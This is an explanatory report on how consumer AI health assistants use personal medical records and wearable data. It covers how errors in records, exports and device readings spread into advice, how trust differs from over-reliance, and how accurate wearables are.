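# Personalised Context in AI Advice: Effects on User Trust and on the Spread of Errors

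## What personalised context is and how it can help or harm

Personalised context is information about a particular user that an AI model receives when it answers that user. It can include medical records, readings from a watch, or things the user typed in an earlier conversation. For example, a chatbot with access to a user's test results can tell them how their cholesterol has changed since the spring. Without personalised context, it has only the question and the general knowledge of its language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text.

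Consumer assistants that read medical records are new. Verily, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, released one in late 2025. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic had done so by January 2026, and Microsoft followed in March, according to Athni (2026) in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*. Hospital AI tools, by contrast, work under the hospital's rules and alongside its clinicians. Patients choose consumer assistants themselves and often use them before any professional has assessed the problem, as Xie, Liu and Liu (2026) stress in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*.

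An answer that takes account of the user's medications, allergies and test results should contain fewer mistakes than a generic one. But people may also believe it more, even when it is wrong, because it seems to come from someone who has read their medical records. Whether users end up better off depends on the size of each effect, and few studies have measured both.

### How a record or reading reaches an answer

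Health in ChatGPT, which lets OpenAI's chatbot read personal health data, is a good example of personalised context. OpenAI announced a limited release on 7 January 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, and began opening the feature to US adults on free and paid plans on 23 July. By then more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available*. Most of them had no records connected, since users can ask health questions without connecting any.

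A user who wants personalised answers starts by connecting accounts. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* lists Apple Health (the iPhone's store of health and fitness data), the patient portals of supported US providers, and the health companies One Medical and Function Health. A portal supplies the personal health record, which is the copy of medical data that a patient can see, manage and share. The hospital's own system is called the electronic health record. If OpenAI does not support a clinic, that clinic's records will be missing, and the remaining data may not show the gap.

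The data then take a few minutes to sync, or longer if the history is long, and some change or are lost in the process. Readings from an Oura ring or a Garmin watch reach ChatGPT only if the owner has set the device's app to share them with Apple Health. Many of the numbers that owners care about, such as sleep stage or cardio fitness, are derived metrics, which the device calculates from sensor signals rather than measuring directly. Proprietary scores built on these metrics may not transfer at all, and ChatGPT may show a different figure from the device's own app.

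During set-up, the user can review the imported conditions and medications, remove what no longer applies and add family history. A record can still list a drug after the patient has stopped taking it. Corrections made in ChatGPT don't change the hospital's record or Apple Health, so the next assistant the user connects starts from the old list.

When a user asks a question, software has to select which data to use. OpenAI says little about how this works beyond "when relevant", though a user can type "@Health" to ask for personal data explicitly. More is public about Anthropic's assistant, Claude, which gets medical records through the company HealthEx. HealthEx collects them from providers over the standard interfaces for patient access, and Claude then retrieves only specific portions, according to HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude*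 (2026). The connector's directory entry, Anthropic's *HealthEx*, lists separate tools for medications, lab results, vital signs, allergies and conditions, among others, plus a general search. Data the model does not fetch cannot inform the answer. If it responded to a question about dizziness by looking up lab results but not medications, it could discuss anaemia at length and never mention the user's blood-pressure pill.

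The model then writes an answer. Grounding means basing that answer on the supplied data, so that a reader can check its statements against them. When grounding fails, the answer may contain a confabulation, a detail that appears nowhere in the data. If the data do not support an answer, the model can also decline to give one, which researchers call abstention.

Finally, the user reads the answer and may act on it. The user can stop some mistakes at this step. These are checkable errors, which the user can recognise from their own knowledge. For example, a user who gave up a drug in March will notice if the answer assumes they still take it. Most people can't check for a misread trend in kidney function. Error propagation is the whole process in which a mistake in the data passes through the later steps into the advice and then into what the user does.

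Some people act on what chatbots tell them. In a survey that Gallup ran between October and December 2025, 14% of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days reported skipping a healthcare visit because of its advice. The survey does not establish whether the advice was wrong or drew on personal data, and skipping the visit may have been sensible.

### When the assistant may look

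In the January version of the feature, users had to go to a separate health space inside ChatGPT to get the full benefit, and nothing from that space carried over into their other chats. OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that early users held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. Health questions came up while people were doing something else, such as looking for a recipe without a particular allergen.

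Since July, OpenAI has let ChatGPT draw on connected data in any conversation, if the user permits it. At launch, a prompt appeared before each use, and the user could allow access once or always. Choosing to always allow it turned off the prompts.

That default lasted less than two months. On 14 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, new Health connections began to follow the user's general setting for plugins. Unless the user has changed that setting, ChatGPT now uses the data whenever they seem relevant, without asking each time. It still guards sensitive actions, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to do without the prompts. (This is a share of users, and has nothing to do with the similar figure for conversations in the early test.)

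The change is convenient and follows what most users wanted. But users no longer see the prompt reminding them, just before they read an answer, that their own records will shape it. That was a good moment to consider whether the records were right. OpenAI has not said whether the prompt led anyone to check them.

Other design choices give errors more ways to spread. ChatGPT can send updates without being asked when a new record arrives or when it detects a trend in Apple Health data, so a faulty reading can trigger an unrequested message. It can also create memories from conversations that use health data and use them to personalise later chats. OpenAI does not create memories directly from synced data, but a mistake that enters a conversation could be saved as a memory and reappear weeks later, even if the record has since changed.

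### Comparable products and how many people share their data

Anthropic offers the HealthEx link to subscribers on Claude's Pro and Max plans, and in January 2026 it added Apple Health in beta for US subscribers on those plans, as MacRumors reported in *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026). Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* describes a preview for adult US subscribers to Microsoft 365 that uses connected records and wearable data in conversations and to generate suggestions, but does not store those records or data. Google's Health Coach, which runs on its Gemini models, has been available worldwide since 19 May 2026 to subscribers paying $9.99 a month, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). It can summarise medical records and track sleep and exercise, according to Google's *A new era for your wellness*.

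The best figure for how many people share their medical data with AI comes from KFF, a US health policy research organisation, which surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Of those who use AI for health information, 41% had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to get explanations or advice. They make up 13% of all US adults. The survey ended months before ChatGPT's wide launch, so it offers little evidence about accounts that sync automatically. Someone who uploads a lab report has also at least had the document in hand, which may not be true of someone who connects a portal, and this difference matters for errors.

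In June 2026, 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier (KFF, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults that same month and found that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Nearly all of those who use chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, which is a weaker judgment than finding it correct.

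People are less comfortable with the sharing itself. Among chatbot health users, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable giving a chatbot personal health information, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable, according to Pew Research Center's *Mixed comfort levels sharing personal health information with chatbots*. In the KFF survey, 65% of the people who had already shared medical information said they worried about its privacy. A user can worry about who sees the data without doubting the chatbot's answer.

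### What context adds and what it can spoil

Personalised context can help because patients often do not know which facts matter. A model may do very well when given a full description of a case, but badly with a real user who leaves out a crucial detail that the model does not ask about. A connected medical record can supply that detail without the user having to mention it.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Google had Gemini answer the same health questions with and without a patient's record. Clinicians and grading software judged the answers. No patient acted on them, so the study tested how personalisation changes the model's answers but not how it affects patients. When asked about the clinical significance of tachycardia, a fast heart rate, the model gave a competent textbook explanation without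 the record. With the record, it pointed out that this patient's tachycardia was persistent and might help explain her other symptoms, which included weight loss and chronic fatigue. In another case, a user asked how to sleep better with insomnia, and the answer written without the record did not raise the possibility that the user's existing medications were contributing to the problem.

The same study shows that context can make an answer worse. The model sometimes treated discontinued drugs as current, and sometimes relied too heavily on accurate data. For example, when asked how to treat skin redness, it offered only explanations that fitted the patient's listed history, such as hand dermatitis and lymphedema. Clinicians flagged the reply as potentially harmful because it left out other possible causes and did not explicitly tell the patient to see a doctor.

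This last kind of error rightly worries people who study trust. The personal data that make the skin-redness answer wrong would also make it persuasive, because all the details the patient could check, the dermatitis and the lymphedema, are true.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Researchers measure users' responses to advice in several ways, and treating these measures as interchangeable causes much confusion. Trust is a user's belief that an adviser is competent and well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows the advice. Either can occur without the other. A person may trust an assistant but ignore its advice to give up salt, or doubt the assistant but follow its advice because their next doctor's appointment is six weeks away.

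Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and it is measured as the share of wrong advice that people follow. A rise in reliance alone does not show whether personalisation helps or harms, because people should follow personalised answers more if those answers are better. The rise is harmful if people also follow more of the wrong answers, and a study can only detect this if it includes answers that the researchers know to be wrong. Questionnaires about trust cannot detect it. Apple has just begun a study of how people use conversational health AI and plans to recruit 200,000 participants in the United States, as Landi (2026) reports in *HLTH26*. The study's topics include response quality and what drives consumer trust, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*. To provide evidence about over-reliance, the study would have to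 link trust and response quality to what people did after each answer.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a user whose assistant has read their whole medical record may assume there is no drug interaction because the assistant didn't mention one. Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. People who have received many unimportant warnings pay less attention to later ones, including those that matter. An assistant that sends proactive updates could cause both in the same person, who would dismiss its warnings but believe everything else it said.

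### Counting the harm

A simple product puts the two effects on one scale:

harmful acceptances = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that users follow

The first factor depends on the data and the model, and the second depends on the user. The figures below are invented, only to show how the factors trade off.

| Invented case | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of wrong answers that users follow | Harmful acceptances per 100 answers |
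|---|---|---|---|
| Generic advice | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Personalised advice, moderate rise in following | 6 | 60% | 3.6 |
| Personalised advice, break-even | 6 | about 67% | 4.0 |
| Personalised advice, larger rise in following | 6 | 70% | 4.2 |

In this example, personalisation cuts the error rate from 10% to 6%, but users still follow wrong advice more often than with generic answers if they accept 70% of the remaining errors. The break-even point is about 67% (4.0 divided by 6), because users of generic answers follow wrong advice in 4.0% of cases. If personalised answers were wrong less than 4% of the time, they would be better than generic ones even for users who followed all of them.

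The second factor, over-reliance, can rise without anyone becoming more gullible. Suppose that five of the ten generic errors are easy to spot and users follow 10% of those, while the other five are hard to spot and users follow 70%. Users then follow an average of 0.5 easy errors and 3.5 hard ones, the same total of 4.0 as before. If the medical record eliminates four of the easy errors and users behave as they did, they follow 0.1 easy errors and 3.5 hard ones, or 3.6 of the remaining six. Over-reliance rises from 40% to 60% because a larger share of the remaining errors are hard to spot.

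Removing errors therefore cannot raise the total by itself. Personalisation can leave users worse off on this measure only if it adds errors that generic advice would not have contained, as with the skin redness, or leads people to follow errors they would otherwise have rejected.

Nobody can safely multiply an error rate from one study by the rate at which people follow wrong advice in another, unless the errors were of similar kinds. Most published figures give only one of these rates. Fierce Healthcare reported that an OpenAI executive said at the July launch that the company's latest models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should. That figure covers the error rate for one dangerous kind of error, in the company's own evaluations. It doesn't measure how often people follow the remaining wrong answers.

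The product excludes good advice that people reject, so it omits most of the damage from alert fatigue. It is also a rate per 100 answers, so it doesn't reflect how many personalised answers an assistant gives. An assistant that consults the record in every conversation will give many more than one available only in a separate space.

The largest omission is the severity of errors. Xie and colleagues place the uses of these assistants on a continuum of risk, from general health education and sleep coaching at the low end to medication advice and interpreting diagnoses at the high end. A single conversation can span the whole range, and personal data may well push it towards the high end, since a user with a connected medication list has more reason to ask about doses. If each accepted error in personalised advice did a quarter more damage on average than one in generic advice, the 3.6 errors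 in the table would do as much damage as 4.5 generic ones, and the apparent gain would be a loss.

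## Errors already present in medical records

How often a personalised answer is wrong depends partly on the record behind it, and medical records contained mistakes long before AI models began to read them. The studies below compare records with reports from patients and pharmacists or with other documents. None of them gave patients AI advice or varied personalisation, so they do not show how an assistant or its user handles the errors in a record.

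*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three US health systems that let people read their doctors' notes. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% had at some point found what they thought was a mistake, excluding typing errors. Of those, 42.3% called the worst mistake serious (32.4% somewhat, 9.9% very), or about 9% of all readers. The survey did not measure the error rate per note. The researchers did not check the reports against the records, and only 21.7% of invited patients replied, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

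### Entries that nobody removed

A drug stays on a medication list until someone removes it, and the person who keeps the list may not know that the patient has stopped taking it. An adviser who reads the old entry will conclude that the patient still takes the drug, and may then warn of an interaction that cannot happen, blame the drug for a new symptom, or assume that a disease is being treated when it isn't. Outdated entries about past conditions cause similar trouble. One patient in recovery told Bell and colleagues that their history still described them as an active drug user, which could affect any advice about pain relief.

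Researchers have studied medication lists more than most parts of the record, because they can ask patients what they take. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* covers interviews with 327 patients about their printed lists. The list included a prescription that was no longer current in 39.4% of cases, a duplicate in 33.6%, and a wrong dose in 19.0%. Overall, 65.7% of patients had a discrepancy among their listed prescriptions, and counting missing prescriptions raised this to 77.7%. About one listed prescription in ten was out of date, but the average list had eight prescriptions, so most patients had at least one discrepancy.

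Medication records in other countries have similar discrepancies. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications as reported by patients*, a 2026 study of older patients on many drugs, found that the patient and the general practitioner disagreed on the name, dose or frequency of 23% of medications. It puts the range across primary care studies at 20–40% of medications and 70–80% of patients. *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* found that only 35.5% of patients at a Spanish emergency department had an electronic prescription record that matched what they used. A mismatch doesn't always mean the list is wrong, since patients forget things and some don't take what their doctor still wants them to take. But an adviser that assumes the patient takes everything on the list could still be wrong about what they take.

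Records can be more accurate for a single drug. *Accuracy of Electronic Health Record–Documented Aspirin for Primary Prevention in Adult Outpatients* found that records at two US clinics were right 85.3% of the time about whether patients over 40 took preventive aspirin, judged by the patients' own reports.

Stopped drugs also remain on medication lists because clinics and pharmacies keep separate lists. A doctor can record the stop in the clinic's system without the pharmacy being told. *CancelRx case study* cites an earlier study that traced 41% of the differences between clinic and pharmacy lists to discontinued drugs. (CancelRx is an electronic message that lets a clinic cancel a prescription.) *CancelRx implementation* describes research which found that pharmacies later dispensed up to 5% of the drugs that prescribers had stopped, and that 34% of those met criteria for a high risk of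 harm. When a pharmacy dispenses a stopped drug, the out-of-date entry can become true again because the patient goes home with the drug.

### Care that happened elsewhere

A typical patient on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, sees two primary care doctors and five specialists across four practices (Rudin, Chhatiawala and colleagues, 2026, *Approaches to Collect Comprehensive Electronic Patient Data Across Multiple Providers and Payers*). An AI adviser that has only one practice's record will tend to assume that anything missing from it doesn't exist. If the medication list has no asthma inhaler, for example, the adviser will reason as if the patient had no asthma.

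Medication lists can omit more drugs than they wrongly retain. *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting* reports 96 discrepancies between the hospital's list and actual use among 64 Dutch patients. Of these discrepancies, 60.4% were drugs missing from the list, including an inhaler that a general practitioner had started, and 24.0% were drugs that should no longer have been listed.

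Discrepancies are most common for medicines that people buy themselves. *Using personal health records for medication continuity during transition of care* compares the personal health records of 82 Australian patients with histories taken by pharmacists. The two differed on 21.9% of regular prescription drugs but on 74.5% of non-prescription medicines taken only when needed. Common painkillers usually fall into the second group, and users may well ask a chatbot about them.

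### Wrong codes and wrong patients

Clinics use codes to record diagnoses and bill for tests, and a wrong code can put a medical event in the record that never happened. One patient in the survey by Bell and colleagues saw a doctor about a cold and later found a test for sexually transmitted disease in the notes, because someone had entered the wrong code. An AI adviser would infer a possible exposure and might bring it up when the patient asked about a rash. Another patient, who had once had a collapsed lung, found a diagnosis of lung cancer, which would call for a very different answer to a question about a cough.

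Data filed under the wrong patient lead an adviser to treat two people as one. Of the 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes that Bell and colleagues could classify, 23 (6.5%) concerned notes about someone else. In one case, a transplant centre had mixed up two patients with the same name. In another, a patient found a plan to change their medication based on a stranger's lab results. The 6.5% is a share of the very serious mistakes that patients reported, not the share of records that contain another person's data.

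### Copied text

Doctors and nurses must usually write a new note at each visit, and pasting from an old one is the easiest way to keep important facts in view. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured repeated text at Penn Medicine, a large US health system. They checked all 104 million notes that its staff wrote from 2015 to 2020 for any run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. They found that 50.1% of the text was duplicate. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, though part of that rise may come from the method, since notes from the first year had few earlier notes in the collection to match.

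Duplicate text can be correct. A penicillin allergy that was real last year is probably still real, and some matches come from shared templates, so the study gives no error rate. But when a copied passage is wrong, correcting the original doesn't correct the copies. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that errors can spread this way until nobody can correct them all.

An adviser reading a copied passage may mistake an old symptom or plan for a new one, because the copy has a recent date. It may also mistake repeated copies for confirmation by several clinicians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five doctors each ask a patient about a drug and each independently writes down the wrong answer one time in ten. All five notes will be wrong once in 100,000 cases. If one doctor asks and the other four paste that doctor's sentence, all five notes will be wrong one time in ten. The copies add no evidence,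 so a reader who can't tell that they are copies will trust the five notes far too much.

Notes signed by different people are not necessarily independent. In the Penn data, 45.9% of the duplicate text came from a note by another author.

### Notes written by AI

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, and these introduce errors of their own. In the largest manual check described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. Confabulations appeared in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of these, or roughly six or seven in every 1,000 sentences, could affect diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45%. Readers are less likely to notice omissions because there is no sentence to check.

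Scribes also get details wrong in medication histories. In simulated interviews reported in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe using both visual and audio input made mistakes in 46 of 2,160 data points, or 2%. It recorded a patient's prawn allergy as no known allergies, and it replaced one combination drug with another that shared half its name.

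Some errors are too odd to do much harm. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes an AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into the Dutch word for plant care. It also reports a more plausible error, the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft for a patient who had been describing their cancer history. These figures and examples concern drafts, and how many such errors enter the record depends on how carefully clinicians read before they sign. Once signed, an error looks like any other sentence in the record and may be copied into the next note.

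### What export loses or changes

Even an accurate record can change on its way to a consumer app. According to OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the first version of the feature used an intermediary called b.well to fetch records from providers. Each company along such a route has to translate the data into a form the next can read. In the United States, most of them use FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, and the meaning of a medication list can shift during this translation.

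HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which sets out how US systems should use FHIR, defines the medication list as a statement of what someone prescribed or the patient reported, not what the patient consumes. An "active" drug is one whose entry has the status "active". Drugs of unknown status fall outside that list, but HL7 advises app developers to consider whether to request them too, so two apps can build different lists from the same record. The guide also lets an app build its list from orders alone, without checking whether a pharmacy filled them. Cerner, a medical records company, warns in its documentation for medication requests that its system may not have information on whether the patient filled or took a prescription, and that start and stop dates may not show when the patient took it.

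Some software supports fewer medication statuses than the standard. ModMed's product supports only "active" and "stopped" and turns every other status into "active", according to its *Medication Statement* documentation. If another system sends it a drug marked as completed, on hold or not taken, the drug arrives as active, although the practice must review such changes before they enter the patient's chart. The standard's designers describe a similar problem in *Active Medications*, an archived FHIR Chat discussion. An earlier version of the standard had one field for whether the patient took a drug and another for whether it belonged on the active list. A later version merged them, which made it hard to represent a drug that the patient should be taking but isn't.

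Whole entries can also go missing. An employee of the data company Flexpa requested their own record by two official routes. One returned a single condition, a sore throat, and the other returned eleven but left out a known cat allergy. This is one person's experience, reported on a vendor's blog. *Aggregating multiple real-world data sources using a patient-centered health-data-sharing platform* offers firmer evidence, comparing hospital data with data from a patient-controlled app for 59 people. Of 271 healthcare visits, 13% were missing from the app. All the missing visits belonged to five patients whose connections had failed after mistyped passwords or a hospital software upgrade. An assistant reading the app's data would find that these patients had apparently stopped going to the doctor.

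Zeng, Waxse and Denny (2026), in *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data*, made a much larger comparison, using records from volunteers in the US research programme *All of Us*. The typical diagnosis was about five times as common in records that hospitals supplied as in records that participants shared through patient portals. This result is harder to interpret because the two sets of records came from different people. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to better health among portal users, but they could not rule out that portals also deliver less complete records.

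### Which errors patients can catch

Patients know which drugs they have stopped, which operations they have had and which foot hurts, so they can check what their records say about these. One woman in the survey by Bell and colleagues found a reference to her left testicle in her record. Most patients can't check lab values, codes or tumour measurements in the same way, because they have nothing in memory to compare them with.

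A second document can make up for this. One patient noticed that the summary of a pathology report listed two cancerous lymph nodes while the full report listed three, a difference that changed the treatment options. Another patient's clinician had advised ending a pregnancy because of a measurement of 25 mm, but the patient looked up the ultrasound report and found that the measurement was 2.5 mm. Neither could have known these numbers unaided, and they caught the mistakes by comparing two documents. Someone reading a chatbot's summary may have nothing to compare it with.

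About 80% of patients in the survey felt confident or very confident that they could find mistakes, but the survey did not count the mistakes they missed, so it gives no detection rate. Among readers with a master's degree or doctorate, 25.6% reported a mistake, against 12.0% of those with at most a high school education. More educated patients seem unlikely to have worse records, so the gap suggests that many mistakes go unnoticed. Patients in fair or poor health also reported more mistakes, perhaps because they have longer records. Smaller surveys found lower rates: 12.4% of 210 patients in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* and 17.8% of 445 in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*.

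Patients who find an error in their records do not always get it corrected. Some of the patients who wrote to Bell and colleagues got a correction at once, but others spent months trying or never heard back. For six years, patients in the Swedish region of Uppsala could attach comments to their notes for staff to see. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026) analysed 1,655 of these comments and found that 35.7% concerned inaccuracies. Only 659 people in a region of about 400,000 had used the function, which was not widely advertised, and staff had no legal duty to read the comments. Assistants that ask users to review imported records also depend on people checking them, and some will do so more carefully than others.

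### A stopped blood thinner

The invented case of Ruth shows how these problems combine. After knee surgery she developed a clot in her leg, and the hospital prescribed apixaban, a blood thinner, for three months. She finished the course in March, but nobody closed the order, so the hospital's list still showed apixaban as active. Two later notes also repeated the line "on apixaban" from the first note. When she connected her records to an assistant in October, it received one active order and three notes saying she was on apixaban, all originating from a single prescription.

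Ruth then asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant tells her to avoid it because she takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. It suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead. The warning about the combination is correct, but Ruth no longer takes apixaban. Sayres and colleagues saw Gemini treat discontinued drugs as current even when the records showed they had ended. Ruth's record doesn't show that she stopped, so a model could give this answer even if it read the record perfectly.

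A generic answer would have told Ruth that ibuprofen is usually fine for a few days unless she takes a blood thinner or has certain other conditions. She knows she doesn't take one, so she would have reached the right conclusion herself. The personalised answer relies on the record instead of on what she knows.

Whether she notices the error depends on the wording. If the answer names apixaban, she will probably see the mistake at once. If it only recommends paracetamol as safer "given your current medications", she has nothing to check and misses an error she could easily have recognised.

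The outdated entry would mislead only some people in this way. In *Thromboembolic events, bleeding, and drug discontinuation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a follow-up study of people with an irregular heartbeat, 29.7% stopped the blood thinner they had started on. Only about a quarter of those then went without one, and the rest switched to another. For someone who had switched, the warning about ibuprofen would happen to be correct because they were still taking a blood thinner.

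Ruth loses little by taking paracetamol. The reverse error would be far more dangerous, because if another hospital had put her on apixaban and the assistant had no record of it, it might have told her that ibuprofen was fine. Her old entry could also do serious harm if her calf swelled up and she asked whether to see a doctor. An assistant that assumes she is still taking a blood thinner may judge another clot unlikely and tell her to wait.

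## Errors in wearable data and how they become health statements

Wearable data contain errors from the start, unlike Ruth's apixaban entry, which was correct at first and became an error only because nobody closed it. A smartwatch senses little more than light and movement at the wrist, so even the heart rate it shows is an estimate.

Researchers check the accuracy of such estimates by having volunteers wear both the device and a reference instrument, then comparing the results. These validation studies test only the number the device shows. None of those below gave anyone AI advice or varied personalisation. The evidence on how AI turns such numbers into statements about someone's health is a journalist's test of ChatGPT and Claude on his own data.

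### From light and movement to a fitness score

Most watches and rings detect the pulse by shining light, usually green, into the skin and measuring how much comes back. Blood absorbs green light, so the returning light flickers with each heartbeat. As Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) explain in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, the flicker is a small signal on top of a much larger steady one. A sensor that shifts on the skin can easily disturb the flicker. A separate sensor records movement.

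Software can measure heart rate by counting beats. Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, is harder to measure because the software must time each beat exactly. Suppose a heart beats precisely every 1,000 milliseconds and the software places one beat 20 milliseconds late. The interval before that beat becomes 1,020 milliseconds and the one after it 980. The measured heart rate is still 60 beats a minute, but the perfectly regular heartbeat now appears to vary.

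Watches estimate sleep stages even less directly. In a sleep laboratory, technicians identify the stages from brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone, none of which a watch records. As *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* (2026) describes, a watch relies on the drop in movement and heart rate during sleep. It can therefore record someone lying still with a book as asleep.

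Cardio fitness, or VO2 max, is the most oxygen the body can use in exercise, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. A laboratory measures it by analysing a person's breath while they run on a treadmill to exhaustion. An Apple Watch estimates it from heart rate and GPS data recorded during ordinary outdoor walks, runs and hikes, along with the wearer's age, sex, height and weight. Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*, point out that errors in these inputs may compound. The estimate can also be wrong when the sensor measures heart rate correctly, because heat, a steep path, caffeine or a heavy bag can raise the heart rate and the software may treat this as a sign of poor fitness.

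Error tends to grow along this chain because each calculation carries forward earlier errors and adds its own. The standard deviations of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 3 and 4 give a total of 5.

### How large the errors are

*Keeping Pace with Wearables* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) combines 24 systematic reviews covering 249 validation studies of consumer devices. The team plans to keep updating it. Heart-rate readings were typically within about 3% of the reference measurement. Readings of heart-rate variability were close to the reference at rest but less accurate during movement. Devices often overestimated total sleep by more than 10%, and their estimates of energy use ranged from 21% too low to 15% too high.

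Most devices had no such evidence. Of 310 wearables released since 2003, researchers had validated 34 for at least one measure. Checking all 310 for five common measures would take 1,550 validations, but Doherty and colleagues found 54. By the time they wrote, manufacturers had withdrawn or replaced every device in the studies. Nobody had formally validated the "readiness" and "body battery" scores that several companies calculate from other metrics.

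Newer studies also find that wearables are more accurate for simple figures than for derived ones. In *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025), 13 healthy adults slept in various wearables and a chest strap that records the heart's electrical activity, for 536 nights in all. The average absolute error, which ignores whether a reading was too high or too low, was 1.7% to 3.0% for resting heart rate, or one to two beats a minute. For heart-rate variability it was 6% to 16%, depending on the device. *Biostrap Kairos Wristband Versus Electrocardiography for Resting Heart Rate Variability Assessment* (Flatt, Blalock and colleagues, 2025) tested about 30 young adults and found excellent agreement between the wristband and electrocardiography on resting heart rate, but poor agreement on several measures of variability.

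The WHOOP band had the largest heart-rate error in the study by Dial and colleagues. Two WHOOP employees, Grosicki and Presby (2025), objected in *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence* that a fair comparison has to match the conditions under which each device measures. They have an interest in the result, but their objection has some force because WHOOP gives more weight to the last period of deep sleep, while Dial and colleagues compared its figure with an average for the whole night.

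A smartwatch measures energy use much less reliably than heart rate. *Criterion Validity of Smartwatches for Measuring Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure* (2026) found that an Apple Watch's heart rate readings were off by an average of 1.8 beats a minute during resistance exercise. But the energy figures from all four watches in the study had almost no agreement with breath analysis, scoring 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three of the four substantially overestimated the energy used.

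Walking is easier to measure if the wearer chooses the right setting. *Comparison of smartwatch-derived energy expenditure estimation during outdoor activities* (2026) found an average error of 13% with the watch in its walking mode and more than twice that in its generic mode. An assistant that reads only the calorie total would have no information about which mode produced it.

In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025) had 62 adults each wear two to four trackers for one night in a sleep laboratory in Antwerp. All six models correctly identified more than 90% of the time people spent asleep, but only 29% to 52% of the time they spent awake. Agreement on sleep stages ranged from 0.21 for a Garmin to 0.53 for an Apple Watch, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An assistant using this data may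 therefore tell someone who lay awake for hours that they slept well.

### Cardio fitness and the 13% figure

*Validity of Estimating the Maximal Oxygen Consumption by Consumer Wearables* (Molina-Garcia, Notbohm and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 403 participants. Devices that estimate VO2 max from exercise had an average error close to zero (−0.09), but the errors for individuals ranged from about −10 to +10. Someone whose true value is 40 could get a reading of 30 or 50. The abstract of the review by Doherty and colleagues wrongly presents this range as a percentage by which wearables overestimate fitness. The main text reports the range correctly, but a model that retrieved only the abstract could repeat the mistake.

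The Apple Watch has done worse on average in independent tests. A widely read newspaper test, described below, reported that the watch's VO2 max estimates run low by an average of 13%. The figure probably comes from a 2025 study by Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues. *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* tested 28 people on a treadmill and found an average absolute error of 13.3%. Absolute error measures the size of errors but not their direction, so this result does not show that the watch reads 13% low. A watch that read 13% too high for half its wearers and 13% too low for the rest would have an average absolute error of 13%, but would be right on average.

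The watch in that study underestimated fitness by an average of 6.07 points against a laboratory mean of 49.35, or about 12%. This is close to the absolute error because most of the errors went in the same direction. Tests of the newer Series 10 on 35 people gave almost the same result, with an absolute error of 13.2% and an underestimate of about 12%. When Lambe and colleagues sorted those 35 people into standard fitness bands, the watch's estimates put only five in the right band and 18 at least two bands away.

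Most of these volunteers were young and very fit, and the error may differ for other people. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake*, Caserman, Yum and colleagues (2024) tested 19 people with an Apple Watch Series 7. The watch underestimated maximum oxygen uptake by 12 points on average for the five fittest people, but overestimated it by 3.8 points for the three least fit. Three people are far too few to show that the watch generally overestimates for less fit users, although studies of other brands have found the same tendency.

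If the pattern holds, raising everyone's reading would make it less accurate for the least fit people, who most need an accurate one. The three least fit people had an average reading of 38.9 and a true average of 35.1. An assistant that assumed the watch read 13% low would raise 38.9 to 44.7, even further from the true average.

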